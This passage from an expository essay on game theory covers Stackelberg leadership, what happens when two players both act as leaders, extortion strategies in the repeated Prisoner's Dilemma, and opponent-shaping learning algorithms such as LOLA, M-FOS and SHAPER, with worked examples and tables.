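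If firm 1 leads, it knows that firm 2 will make (12 − *q*₁)/2, so firm 1's profit is *q*₁(12 − *q*₁)/2, which is highest at *q*₁ = 6. Firm 2 then makes 3, the margin is 3, and the profits are 18 and 9. If both firms lead, both make 6. The margin is then 0 and neither earns anything, though either could earn 9 by cutting its output to 3. The game is non-coincidental, and each firm's penalty is 18.

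Wako and Ohta show that two leaders earn zero profit for any straight-line demand curve and equal costs, so the result doesn't depend on the number 12. Each leader makes half the quantity that would bring the margin to zero, so together they make all of it. Wako and Ohta think this happens in practice and point to Japanese retailers of beer and frozen food, whose price wars have pushed margins close to zero or below. This evidence is at most suggestive, since price wars can have many causes besides two firms each expecting the other to follow.

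In Chicken, the outcome with one leader and one follower is an equilibrium, but in the duopoly it isn't. When firm 2 makes 3, firm 1's best response is 4.5, which would raise its profit from 18 to 20.25. As Puu notes in *Stackelberg*, even a successful leader would earn more for a while by switching to its best response. A leader has to keep producing a quantity that it would change if it took the follower's quantity as fixed, and when both firms try to lead, both do this.

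d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet find that the game becomes solvable if one firm's costs are high enough to keep it out of the market in equilibrium. For example, suppose firm 1's margin is 12 − *q*₁ − *q*₂ as before, but firm 2's is only 5 − *q*₁ − *q*₂. Firm 1 produces 6 units whether it leads or not, and at that quantity firm 2 would lose money on every unit. Firm 2 can't profitably drive firm 1 out by committing to a positive quantity either, so as a leader it commits to producing nothing. The two commitments then form an equilibrium, but only because firm 1 is effectively a monopolist.

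In the duopoly, both leaders suffer. In another of d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet's examples, which they call Example E, only one does:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Bottom** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The row player always gets 1 more from Bottom than from Top. The column player therefore expects Bottom and chooses Right, and the only equilibrium gives both players 1. With pure commitments, a row player who acts as leader chooses Top, expecting the column player to answer with Left, which would give the row player 4. A column player who acts as leader knows that the row player will answer either move with Bottom, so it chooses Right and expects 1.

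They play Top and Right. The row player gets 0 instead of 4, a penalty of 4, while the column player gets 3 instead of 1, a penalty of −2. The row player has tried to be trustworthy, and the column player benefits without reciprocating. Each would still prefer to switch, since Bottom would give the row player 1 and Left would give the column player 4.

If the row player can commit to mixtures, it chooses Top only half the time, just enough to make Left as good as Right for the column player. It then expects a payoff of 4.5 but gets 0.5. Its penalty is still 4, the column player's is −1, and the game remains non-coincidental.

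The column player has no dominant strategy in this game, because its best response depends on what the row player does. The game differs in this way from the Prisoner's Dilemma, where both players have one. A row player who could commit to Top would change the column player's behaviour, so commitment is valuable even though the game has only one equilibrium.

d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet use the example to make a point about threats. At its equilibrium, neither player could lower the other's payoff by switching. They call an outcome with this property a twisted equilibrium, and prove that if it is also Pareto-optimal, it is a shared Stackelberg-point. (An outcome is Pareto-optimal if no other outcome is better for one player without being worse for the other.) Their example has no threats at its equilibrium, but it fails the other condition, since both players prefer Top and Left. So two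 players can collide as leaders even if neither has any way to hurt the other from where they would otherwise have ended up.

### A game with no equilibrium

The Impossible Market is the strangest member of the class. Letcher (2020), in *On the Impossibility of Global Convergence in Multi-Loss Optimization*, built it to show that no reasonable learning algorithm can be sure of settling down in every game. Each player picks any real number. One part of the payoffs is a pure contest, which takes from X whatever it gives to Y:

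$$g(x, y) = xy + \frac{y^4}{4(1 + x^2)} - \frac{x^4}{4(1 + y^2)}$$

The full payoffs are

$$R^x(x, y) = \frac{x^2}{2} - \frac{x^6}{6} - g(x, y)$$

$$R^y(x, y) = \frac{y^2}{2} - \frac{y^6}{6} + g(x, y)$$

The −*x*⁶/6 and −*y*⁶/6 terms make very large numbers ruinous for whoever picks them.

In an equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing its number slightly, so each player's payoff must have zero slope in its own number. Letcher proves that this happens only at *x* = 0 and *y* = 0. But at that point each player's payoff is at a local minimum in its own number, so either player would gain by moving in either direction. So no pair of numbers is a Nash equilibrium.

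Levi and colleagues searched a grid of strategies and found that the best commitment for each leader is 0. If X commits to 0, Y's payoff is −*y*⁶/6 + *y*²/2 + *y*⁴/4, which is highest when *y* is about 1.27 or −1.27. X's payoff is then −*y*⁴/4, so the most X can expect as a leader is about −0.654.

If Y also leads, Y picks 0 too, and both get 0. Each does better than it expected, because the other isn't best-responding, so the arrogance penalty is −0.654. The pair still isn't an equilibrium, because either player could gain about 0.76 by moving to 1.27, at the other's expense.

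Levi and colleagues recommend the leaders' pair as a robust choice in this game. Many learning algorithms circle the origin without settling, and their payoffs periodically drop below −1, whereas a player who stays at 0 gets −0.654 even against a best response. But this compares a steady payoff with the lowest payoffs in a cycle, so it shows that committing to 0 is safer, not that it gives a higher average payoff. The game also provides little evidence about markets, despite its name. Letcher designed it to have no satisfactory outcome, and leaves open whether anything similar arises in practical machine learning.

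### Instability and harm

For each game, the table lists what the leaders expect, what they get, and what each could gain by switching alone. The first value in each pair is for X, the row player or firm 1, depending on the game. The entries for Conitzer's game and Example E assume pure commitments, and the entry for the Ultimatum Game assumes that Y always rejects an unfair split.

| Game | The two leaders' choices | Expected | Received | Gain from switching | Arrogance penalty |
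|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Coincidental** | | | | | |
| Stag Hunt | stag, stag | 10, 10 | 10, 10 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | defect, defect | −2, −2 | −2, −2 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Matching Pennies | fair toss, fair toss | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Awkward Game | cooperate 60%, cooperate 75% | 2.6, 4.25 | 2.5, 2.6 | 0, 0 | 0.1, 1.65 |
| **Non-coincidental** | | | | | |
| Chicken | straight, straight | 1, 1 | −100, −100 | 99, 99 | 101, 101 |
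| Baby Chicken | straight, straight | 1, 1 | −3, −3 | 2, 2 | 4, 4 |
| Bach or Stravinsky | Bach, Stravinsky | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |
| Eagle Game | cooperate, defect | 4, 3 | −4, −1 | 6, 2 | 8, 4 |
| Ultimatum Game | unfair, reject | 8, 5 | 0, 0 | 5, 2 | 8, 5 |
| Tandem | 3, 3 | 5, 5 | −30, −30 | 25, 25 | 35, 35 |
| Cournot duopoly | 6, 6 | 18, 18 | 0, 0 | 9, 9 | 18, 18 |
| Conitzer's game | Down, Left | 2, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 1 |
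| Example E | Top, Right | 4, 1 | 0, 3 | 1, 1 | 4, −2 |
| Impossible Market | 0, 0 | −0.654, −0.654 | 0, 0 | 0.76, 0.76 | −0.654, −0.654 |

Whether a game is coincidental depends only on the "gain from switching" column, where every non-coincidental game has at least one entry above zero. A positive entry means the game is unstable, while the penalty measures harm to the leaders. Instability and harm often occur together, but the Impossible Market is unstable and harms neither leader, and Example E is unstable and harms only one.

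Since each game has its own units, only the signs of the penalties can be compared from one game to another, not their sizes.

In a coincidental game without ties, the penalties are zero because each leader does what the other expected a follower to do. The Awkward Game's positive penalties come from its ties.

A zero penalty doesn't make an outcome good, because the leader may have expected little. The two prisoners each expect −2 and get it, although they could both have had −1. The penalty also includes only the players' payoffs. When both firms in the duopoly act as leaders, they lose all their profit, but their customers get 12 units at cost price instead of the 8 that the firms would have sold in equilibrium.

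## Does repeating the game change the answer?

The Prisoner's Dilemma is coincidental when played once, because each prisoner defects whatever the other commits to. If the prisoners meet repeatedly, a player can commit to a way of responding to the other's moves, which may give the other a reason to cooperate. Whether a repeated game is coincidental depends on which strategies the players may use. This matters because many experiments with learning algorithms use repeated games.

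### Tit-for-tat or always defecting

A strategy for a repeated game is a rule that picks an action after every possible history. A memory-one strategy depends only on the last round. It consists of an opening move and four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible outcome of the last round. Always defecting is a memory-one strategy in which all four probabilities are zero. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move.

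Levi and colleagues study a restricted version of the repeated game, in which each player picks a single number that places its strategy somewhere between always defecting and tit-for-tat. Consider the two end points first. Suppose each round counts 0.96 times as much as the one before, which is the discount that Levi and colleagues use in an experiment with the unrestricted game. The weighted averages per round are then:

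| | Y plays tit-for-tat | Y always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **X plays tit-for-tat** | −1, −1 | −2.04, −1.92 |
| **X always defects** | −1.92, −2.04 | −2, −2 |

This is a Stag Hunt, with tit-for-tat as the stag. A leader who commits to tit-for-tat gets −1, because the follower then prefers tit-for-tat too, while a leader who commits to defecting gets −2. Levi and colleagues find that, over the whole range of strategies, both leaders still choose tit-for-tat and get −1 each. The restricted game is coincidental, and leading in it gets the prisoners out of mutual defection.

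### Extortion

With all memory-one strategies available, a leader can do better than tit-for-tat. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that X can tie the two players' average payoffs together, whatever Y does. Let $s_X$ and $s_Y$ be the averages per round over a long game, and let *P* be the payoff for mutual defection, here −2. X can enforce

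$$s_X - P = k\,(s_Y - P), \qquad k > 1$$

A player's surplus is the amount by which its average payoff exceeds *P*, and X's surplus is always *k* times Y's. Press and Dyson call strategies that enforce this ratio extortionate.

For *k* = 4, one such strategy never cooperates after Y has defected, and cooperates with probability 2/3 after Y has cooperated:

| Last round | X's chance of cooperating next | Change in that chance | X's surplus − 4 × Y's surplus |
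|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 2/3 | −1/3 | 1 − 4 = −3 |
| Only X cooperated | 0 | −1 | −1 − 8 = −9 |
| Only Y cooperated | 2/3 | +2/3 | 2 + 4 = 6 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The third column compares X's chance of cooperating next with what it just did, counting cooperation as 1 and defection as 0. In every row it is one ninth of the last column. A probability can't keep rising or falling forever, so over a long game the changes average out to zero. The last column must therefore also average zero, which is the relation X wanted to enforce. This short proof comes from *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund, 2012). Press and Dyson's original proof sets a determinant to zero, so the wider family of strategies that enforce a linear relation is called "zero-determinant".

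If Y always defects, so does X, and both get −2. If Y always cooperates, X cooperates two-thirds of the time, so X gets −2/3 and Y gets −5/3. Y can raise its own payoff only by raising X's four times as much, and Press and Dyson show that both payoffs are highest when Y cooperates every time. They also prove that a longer memory doesn't help Y, because against a memory-one player, any strategy with a longer memory gives the same scores as some memory-one strategy.

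For other values of *k*, Hilbe and colleagues' formula has X return a cooperation with probability (*k* + 2)/(2*k* + 1). At *k* = 1 this is tit-for-tat. Against a follower who always cooperates, X gets

$$-\frac{k+2}{2k+1}$$

which rises from −1 towards −0.5 as *k* grows, while Y's payoff falls from −1 towards −2.

If the number players choose in the restricted game is the probability of cooperating after the other player cooperates, that game already includes these extortion strategies. But the game has no follower who keeps cooperating after the other player defects. Tit-for-tat answers each defection with another, so cooperation soon dies out against an extortioner, and neither player has any surplus.

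Extortion succeeds only if the other player gives in. Press and Dyson ran ten simulations in which Y climbed the gradient of its own payoff against a fixed extortioner, X, with *k* = 5. With the conventional payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, X reached its maximum of 3.94 every time, and Y got 1.59. They didn't prove that this always happens. People can refuse an unfair split out of spite or in the hope of a better offer, but Press and Dyson point out that refusing is futile if X has fixed its strategy and is no longer watching. An experiment with human subjects, *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, fits this. When the game was long enough and the subjects knew that they faced a computer, an extortionate program earned more than a generous one. After some learning, people cooperated with both at similar rates.

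### The most a leader can secure

Levi and colleagues call extortion the Stackelberg strategy of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma because it does best against an opponent who approximately best-responds. They don't prove that no other strategy does better, but that follows from a result on repeated Stackelberg games.

*Efficient Stackelberg Strategies for Finitely Repeated Games* (Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Kearns, 2024) studies a leader who can commit to any algorithm, with unlimited memory and randomness. The follower's threat value is the lowest payoff to which the leader can hold a follower who best-responds in a single round. A follower who best-responds never averages less than this per round, so the leader can't do better than the mixture of outcomes it most prefers among those that give the follower at least the threat value.

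In the Prisoner's Dilemma the threat value is −2. The leader's best mixture is mutual cooperation half the time and a lone defection by the leader the other half, which gives the leader −0.5 and the follower −2. The leader's payoff from extortion approaches this −0.5 limit, so no other strategy could do more than slightly better. With the conventional payoffs, the same calculation gives the leader 13/3, the limit Press and Dyson report for extortion.

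Collina and colleagues also construct a strategy that approaches the limit when both players know the number of rounds. The leader prescribes a sequence of moves for both players and punishes any departure for the rest of the game. The rounds that are worst for the follower come first. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the leader defects on a cooperating follower for about half the game, then cooperates for the other half. In the last round or two, it lets the follower defect on it, which makes complying throughout worthwhile for the follower.

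SaSa, an algorithm by Levi and colleagues, estimates the leader's best commitment by trying random strategies. They ran it for 5,000 steps against a naive learner, which climbs the gradient of its own payoff and treats the other player's strategy as fixed. Over 100 trials, SaSa averaged −0.730 and the naive learner −1.975. SaSa did better than the −1 of mutual tit-for-tat and covered about 85% of the distance from mutual defection to the −0.5 limit.

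Levi and colleagues take this to suggest that SaSa learned to extort. With these payoffs, a player who cooperates always loses 1 and gives the other player 2, so the averages mean that the naive learner cooperated in about 86% of the rounds and SaSa in 44%. SaSa certainly exploited the naive learner, but the averages don't show whether it enforced a fixed relation between the payoffs, since many lopsided strategies could produce the same two averages.

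### Two extortioners

If both players extort with *k* = 4, X's surplus must be four times Y's, and Y's must be four times X's. X's surplus is then sixteen times itself, so both surpluses must be zero. Both players get −2, as if they had defected from the start. Hilbe and colleagues note that any two extortioners reduce each other's surplus to zero in this way.

Each leader expected −2/3 but gets −2, so the arrogance penalty is 4/3. Either could get −5/3 by always cooperating, so the pair is not a Nash equilibrium and the full memory-one game is non-coincidental. Levi and colleagues don't draw this conclusion, although it follows from their choice of extortion as the leader's strategy. Their examples of games where two leaders do well include only the restricted version of this game.

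The deduction relies on two assumptions. One is that the game is long, because the relation between the payoffs holds only on average and the opening moves matter in a short game. The other concerns ties. A leader can always gain a little by raising *k*, so there is no best finite *k*, and the follower's reward for giving in, 3/(2*k* + 1), shrinks towards zero. At the limit, X cooperates half as often as Y, so Y gets −2 whatever it does. If Y breaks the tie in X's favour and always cooperates, X gets −0.5. Two leaders who play this limiting strategy get −2 each, and neither can gain by switching. Under a literal reading of the 2024 definition, the game is then coincidental, as the Awkward Game is, even though each leader gets 1.5 less than it expected.

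The non-coincidental reading is more convincing, because a leader who wants to be sure the follower will cooperate has to stop short of the limit. The 1980 definition leads to the same conclusion without any need to discuss *k*. A shared Stackelberg-point would have to give each player −0.5, a total of −1, but their payoffs never add up to more than −2 in any round. The full game is therefore not Stackelberg-solvable.

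Hilbe and colleagues studied strategies that spread by evolution. In a large population extortion doesn't last, because a strategy meets itself more often as it spreads. It can last between two separate populations, such as hosts and their symbionts, if one evolves more slowly. In one of their simulations, slow-evolving hosts took more than 90% of the surplus on average. The slower side leads because its strategy changes slowly enough for the other side to adapt to it. The hosts must also not switch to always defecting, even though a host would earn still more that way once the symbionts always cooperate.

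### Stag Hunt, Chicken, and Bach or Stravinsky

Collina and colleagues' method also shows what a leader can secure in the other familiar games, with the payoffs that Levi and colleagues use:

| Game | Follower's threat value | Leader's best payoff, played once | Leader's best average, repeated | Follower's average then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | −2 | −2 | −0.5 | −2 |
| Stag Hunt | 5 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
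| Chicken | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Bach or Stravinsky | 2/3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Repetition helps the leader only in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the other three games, the leader already gets the highest payoff in the table in a single round.

The repeated Stag Hunt is coincidental. If later rounds count even slightly less than earlier ones, a leader can average 10 only by hunting stag from the first round and continuing as long as the other hunter does too. Two leaders who do this get 10 each, the most any strategy could give them.

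In repeated Chicken and repeated Bach or Stravinsky, the simplest way for a leader to secure its best average payoff is to repeat its one-shot commitment every round. If both players do this, the drivers in Chicken crash every time and the friends in Bach or Stravinsky never meet. Either player would gain by always giving way instead, so both repeated games are non-coincidental, like their one-shot versions.

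Two leaders needn't do so badly in Chicken, because there are other ways to lead. *Evolutionary Extortion and Mischief* (Roemheld, 2013) extends extortion to Chicken and other two-by-two games, measuring surplus from the best payoff that a player can guarantee itself. With Levi and colleagues' payoffs, that is the −1 from always swerving. A driver who extorts with a large *k* can get close to 1, and two extortioners average −1 each rather than −100. But extortion is riskier here than in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If Y crashes often enough to fall below −1, the extortioner X falls *k* times as far below it, so Y can punish X while losing less itself. Y has no such advantage against a driver who always goes straight, and that driver gets the full 1 if Y swerves.

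Two leaders can't both get the payoff they expect, whatever they commit to. A driver gets 1 only when the other gets −1, so a commitment that secures an average of 1 leaves the other driver with an average of at most −1. If that driver is also a leader and expected 1, it falls short by at least 2. By the same reasoning, the shortfall in Bach or Stravinsky is at least 1.

Repeating the game does let the players take turns, which they can't do in a single round. Two friends who alternate between Bach and Stravinsky average 1.5 each, compared with 2/3 in the mixed equilibrium. In Chicken, drivers who take turns swerving average 0, compared with −0.01 in the mixed equilibrium. Taking turns needs no threats, since each round's outcome is already an equilibrium of the one-shot game. Two identical copies need some randomness to decide who goes first. Once one driver has swerved and the other hasn't,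 they need to remember only one round to keep alternating, because each can copy what the other just did.

Turn-taking is one of many equilibria. The folk theorem, as Roemheld presents it, states that if the game is likely enough to continue, players can sustain any feasible pair of average payoffs that gives both of them more than some one-shot equilibrium. They do so by threatening to fall back on that equilibrium. Roemheld stresses that the theorem shows only which outcomes are possible, not which the players will reach.

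A leader has no reason to offer to take turns. In Bach or Stravinsky, a follower will go along with the leader's favourite every night, which gives the leader 2 a night instead of the average of 1.5 from taking turns. Only a player who doubts that the other will follow would want to make that offer.

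## How do learning algorithms come to play the leader's strategy?

The leaders described so far know both players' payoffs and work out their best commitment in advance. A learning algorithm instead starts from some strategy, often a random one, and keeps adjusting it as the game goes on. Levi and colleagues argue that many such algorithms approximate the leader's calculation without being told to commit to anything, because they take into account how the other player learns.

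The leader's calculation was

$$x^* = \arg\max_x R^x(x, y^*(x))$$

The inner maximisation, inside $y^*(x)$, finds Y's best response, and the outer one finds X's best commitment. A learner with many possible strategies can rarely solve either exactly. Levi and colleagues replace each with something that takes less computation, and different replacements produce different published algorithms.

### Looking one step ahead

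A naive learner makes no prediction at all and simply climbs the gradient of its own payoff:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \eta \, \frac{\partial}{\partial x} R^x(x_t, y_t)$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size and $y_t$ is Y's current strategy. If Y is learning too, $y_t$ will be out of date by the next step.

Suppose X instead predicts that Y will take one naive step of size *a*, known as the look-ahead rate:

$$\hat{y}(x) = y_t + a \, \frac{\partial}{\partial y} R^y(x, y_t)$$

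This prediction is a crude approximation of $y^*(x)$, since Y moves towards its best response but usually doesn't reach it. X then takes a single step uphill on $R^x(x, \hat{y})$, which crudely approximates the outer maximisation.

There are two ways to take that step. X can treat the prediction as a fixed number, or it can remember that the prediction depends on *x*. In the second case the slope has two parts:

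$$\frac{d}{dx} R^x(x, \hat{y}(x)) = \frac{\partial R^x}{\partial x} + \frac{\partial R^x}{\partial y} \cdot \frac{d\hat{y}}{dx}$$

Both partial derivatives are taken at the predicted $\hat{y}$. Using only the first part gives LookAhead, an algorithm that Zhang and Lesser discovered in 2010 and Letcher and colleagues later named. Using both parts gives exact LOLA. The second part, the shaping term, measures how a change in X's strategy would change Y's next step and how much X would gain or lose as a result.

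LOLA stands for "Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness", and the original version comes from Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*. Instead of calculating X's payoff at the predicted strategy, they extend a straight line from the current one:

$$R^x(x, \hat{y}) \approx R^x(x, y_t) + (\hat{y} - y_t)\,\frac{\partial}{\partial y} R^x(x, y_t)$$

This is a first-order Taylor expansion, which is accurate when Y's step is small. The slope of the right-hand side has three terms: the naive gradient, a correction for Y's predicted move, and the shaping term. Foerster and colleagues dropped the correction to focus on shaping, while Letcher and colleagues kept it. Below, "Taylor LOLA" means the version with all three terms.

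LookAhead is a leader only in a loose sense, because it takes the predicted move as given instead of trying to influence it. Letcher and colleagues argue that this is more realistic, since the other player can't see X's new strategy until the next step. They prove that any point where both naive gradients are zero is also a resting point for LookAhead, which isn't generally true of LOLA. But in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, LookAhead mostly defects, whereas LOLA learns tit-for-tat.

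### Four learners on course for a crash

The difference shows up clearly in Chicken. The following calculation is an illustration and doesn't come from any of the papers. Let *p* and *q* now be the chances that X and Y go *straight* (earlier they were the chances of swerving). The payoffs are then

$$R^x = p - q - 100pq, \qquad R^y = q - p - 100pq$$

X's naive gradient is 1 − 100*q*, so a naive driver backs off whenever the other goes straight more than 1% of the time.

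An exact LOLA driver predicts that Y will move to *q* + *a*(1 − 100*p*). Each increase in *p* lowers this prediction, and X gains when Y goes straight less often. Putting the prediction into $R^x$ and differentiating gives

$$1 - 100q + 20000ap$$

Suppose both drivers are certain to go straight, so *p* = *q* = 1, and the look-ahead rate is 0.01. X predicts that *q* will fall from 1 to 0.01. The table shows what each algorithm makes of this prediction:

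| Learner | Naive gradient | Correction for Y's predicted move | Shaping term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | −99 | – | – | −99 |
| LookAhead | −99 | +99 | – | 0 |
| Original LOLA | −99 | – | +101 | +2 |
| Exact LOLA | −99 | +99 | +101 | +101 |

The naive learner starts to swerve. The exact LOLA driver has a strong incentive to keep going straight, because it expects that doing so will make Y give way. If Y runs the same algorithm, Y's gradient is also +101. Neither driver's probability of going straight can rise above 1, so both keep going straight and get −100 each. At the next step, both will again predict that the other will give way, even though that prediction was just wrong.

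The result depends on the look-ahead rate. Below about 0.005, exact LOLA's gradient at the crash is negative and both drivers start to swerve. LookAhead's gradient is negative below 0.01. A driver becomes stubborn only if it expects a fairly large concession.

Unlike this example, real implementations usually store a strategy as log-odds (also called a logit), a number that can take any value and that a formula converts into a probability. This keeps the probability between 0 and 1, but it changes the size of every step, so the rates above aren't comparable with those in published experiments.

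Using log-odds also separates two algorithms that are identical in the example. With raw probabilities, X's payoff is linear in *q*, so the Taylor expansion is exact and Taylor LOLA equals exact LOLA. With log-odds, the payoff is curved, and Taylor LOLA's linear approximation can overestimate X's payoff, putting it above what X would get if Y gave in completely. Exact LOLA never does this. The difference may help explain why exact LOLA swerved in *COLA*'s experiments while Taylor LOLA crashed, although Levi and colleagues report crashes with exact LOLA too, at a much higher look-ahead rate.

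### Two naive learners don't crash

Two naive drivers have gradients of 1 − 100*q* and 1 − 100*p*. Both gradients are zero at the mixed equilibrium, where each driver goes straight 1% of the time, but this equilibrium is unstable. If X goes straight slightly more often than Y, Y has more reason to back off than X does, so the gap between them grows at an increasing rate.

Suppose X starts at 0.6 and Y at 0.5. Their gradients are −49 and −59, so both back off at first, Y faster than X. Y reaches zero while X still goes straight about a third of the time. X's gradient then becomes +1, and X climbs to 1. This is the pure equilibrium in which X goes straight and Y swerves. In general, the driver who starts more likely to go straight ends up doing so. The drivers approach the mixed equilibrium only if they start exactly equal, and any small difference will push them away from it.

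More generally, *Nash Convergence of Gradient Dynamics in Iterated General-Sum Games* (2013) finds that if two naive learners in a two-action game settle on a pair of strategies, that pair is a Nash equilibrium. But they may never settle. Setting aside the requirement that probabilities stay between 0 and 1, the paper finds two basic kinds of motion, in which the strategies either circle or move apart. Matching Pennies is of the first kind and Chicken is of the second. A crash in Chicken isn't an equilibrium, so naive learners can't settle there.

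The argument about two leaders doesn't cover every standard learning algorithm. Naive learners have other weaknesses, such as defecting in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, but in Chicken their failure to anticipate each other protects them.

Random starting points help exact LOLA drivers too, though less. With a look-ahead rate of 0.01, two drivers who start equal always crash, because their shared gradient, 1 + 100*p*, is always positive. If they start unequal, the gap grows, and one may give way in time. If the drivers update raw probabilities in small steps and the starting points are spread evenly over all combinations, about a third of the starting points lead to a crash and the rest to a pure equilibrium.

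### How much of a leader is LOLA?

One gradient step is usually a poor substitute for a best response, but with the right step size it can match one exactly. In the Tandem game, where two riders pedal with forces *x* and *y*, a step of size 0.5 takes Y to its best response, 1 − *x*. An exact LOLA rider with that look-ahead rate then follows the gradient of the leader's payoff, 2*x* − 1, and pedals harder and harder until it reaches the limit.

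With a smaller rate, two exact LOLA riders stop somewhere in between:

| Look-ahead rate | Sum of the two forces at rest | Payoff to each if they pedal equally |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (naive) | 1 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 1.31 | −0.41 |
| 0.25 | 3 | −6 |
| 0.5 | 6 (the limit) | −30 |

Only the first row is a Nash equilibrium, and only the last is the pair of Stackelberg strategies, so LOLA can converge to points that are neither. *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games* (2019) notes that, in general, the points that attract LOLA learners need not be either Nash or Stackelberg equilibria. LOLA may therefore show a milder form of the failure that Levi and colleagues predict for exact leaders.

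Against a naive partner, an exact LOLA rider leads successfully at any positive look-ahead rate. The naive rider keeps adjusting towards a total force of 1, but at that total the LOLA rider's gradient is still positive (4*a*). The LOLA rider therefore pedals harder and its partner eases off, until one of them reaches the limit.

Experiments against naive learners show the same dependence on the game. In *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022) had several algorithms learn against each other for 100 steps and recorded their average payoffs. In Chicken, LOLA got 0.94 against a naive learner, close to the leader's 1. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, it got only −1.30, while the naive learner got −1.52. LOLA's payoff was worse than mutual cooperation and well short of the −0.5 that a leader can approach. Lu and colleagues suspect that LOLA does badly there because it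 looks only one step ahead. In Chicken, a single learning step already moves the other driver towards swerving, but teaching a defector to cooperate takes longer.

### Waiting for the follower to learn

The obvious remedy is to predict more steps. *The Good Shepherd* (Balaguer, Köster and colleagues, 2022) does this with two nested loops. In the inner loop, a naive learner starts with a random strategy and takes 50 steps against a leader whose strategy stays fixed. In the outer loop, the leader changes its strategy slightly in the direction that would have earned it more, and the inner loop starts again with a new naive learner. The leader can calculate this direction by differentiating through all 50 steps. If it can't, it tries randomly altered versions of its strategy and moves towards those that did well.

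The Good Shepherd is closer to real commitment than LOLA because it gives the follower time to respond to a fixed strategy. A LOLA learner changes its strategy while predicting how the other player will respond to the change.

Unlike the leader's calculation, the outer loop adds up the leader's payoffs over the follower's whole learning path, including the steps before the follower has learned to respond. A commitment that yields a high payoff only after the follower has spent a long time learning may therefore do worse than one that yields a lower payoff sooner. This may happen with extortion in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, since a greedier extortioner gives the follower less reason to cooperate.

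Balaguer and colleagues tested the method in 12 symmetric two-action games, played repeatedly by players who remembered only the previous round. In 11 games, the trained leader did as well as the best of the alternatives, which included tit-for-tat, unconditional strategies and LOLA. In the other, the Prisoner's Dilemma, it did significantly better than all of them. This is what one would expect from a good approximation to a leader, because extortion in that game gives a leader more than any of the simple strategies.

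### Learning to lead by trial and error

LOLA requires the other player's payoffs and strategy, or estimates of them, to predict that player's next learning step. M-FOS (Model-Free Opponent Shaping), the algorithm of Lu and colleagues, needs no such prediction. It treats the other player's learning as part of a larger game, in which each move is a choice of strategy for one episode of the ordinary game. After the episode, the other player updates its own strategy, and M-FOS chooses again. Standard trial-and-error methods search for a rule for choosing strategies that maximizes the total payoff over all the episodes.

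M-FOS learns to shape its opponent even though this search has no shaping term. If going straight makes a naive driver swerve, rules that go straight earn more in later episodes, so training favours them. In Chicken, M-FOS averaged 0.97 against a naive learner, which averaged −1.03. The two payoffs sum to zero unless the drivers crash, when they sum to −200, so the average total of −0.06 implies that they crashed about 3 times in 10,000.

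How closely M-FOS resembles a leader depends on its opponent. Lu and colleagues built an opponent that comes close to the ideal follower. Before playing, it takes a thousand gradient steps towards the best response to M-FOS's next strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. M-FOS averaged −0.71 against it, and the players' payoffs lay close to a straight line that favoured M-FOS, as they do under extortion. Levi and colleagues cite this result as evidence that M-FOS learns the Stackelberg strategy when its opponent approximately best-responds.

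Naive learners aren't ideal followers, and M-FOS exploits this. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, M-FOS averaged −0.51 against a naive learner, which averaged −2.14. A leader committed to one strategy couldn't hold a best-responding follower below its threat value of −2. M-FOS first played tit-for-tat until the naive learner cooperated, then alternated between an extortion-like strategy and defection faster than the naive learner could adapt.

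Matching Pennies separates the two kinds of behaviour more clearly, because a leader can expect at most 0 from any commitment. M-FOS averaged 0.20 against a naive learner by repeatedly drawing it towards one side of the coin and then exploiting it.

Khan, Willi and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games*, trace this advantage to memory. Their algorithm, SHAPER, is a simplified M-FOS that uses a single neural network whose memory lasts through a whole series of episodes against one learning opponent. SHAPER can therefore change its behaviour as that opponent learns. The Good Shepherd has no memory of earlier episodes, so its opponent can learn the best response to it.

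Khan and colleagues compared the three algorithms against naive learners in two grid worlds, where a player has to move around and collect items instead of just picking an action. Each pair shows the trained algorithm's reward per episode, followed by the naive learner's:

| | Matching Pennies grid world | Prisoner's Dilemma grid world |
|---|---|---|
| Good Shepherd | 0.00, 0.00 | 16.16, 24.35 |
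| M-FOS | 0.11, −0.11 | 15.49, 23.88 |
| SHAPER | 0.14, −0.14 | 22.44, 21.49 |

In the first game, the Good Shepherd got exactly what a committed leader should get, and the two algorithms with a longer memory got more. The second game is a warning against assuming that training against naive learners always produces an extortioner. SHAPER and its opponent did about equally well, and the other two algorithms earned less than the learners they were supposed to be leading. (The M-FOS figures are for the better of its two training methods.)

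M-FOS and SHAPER have the same objective as a leader, to do well given how the other player reacts, but they aren't restricted to the leader's strategy. They may act like a leader when that yields the highest payoff, as in Chicken, and differently when another strategy yields more.

The training opponent also matters. M-FOS has a second version, which trains against other M-FOS learners instead of naive ones. According to *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024), the first version commonly learns to exploit its opponents, while the second learns to reciprocate. Levi and colleagues exclude the second version from their argument. They also exclude SOS, a compromise between LOLA and LookAhead that Letcher and colleagues designed to avoid LOLA's arrogance.

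### Getting stuck in the Stag Hunt

Two exact leaders both hunt stag, but learners often end up hunting hare, for a reason unrelated to the conflict between two leaders.

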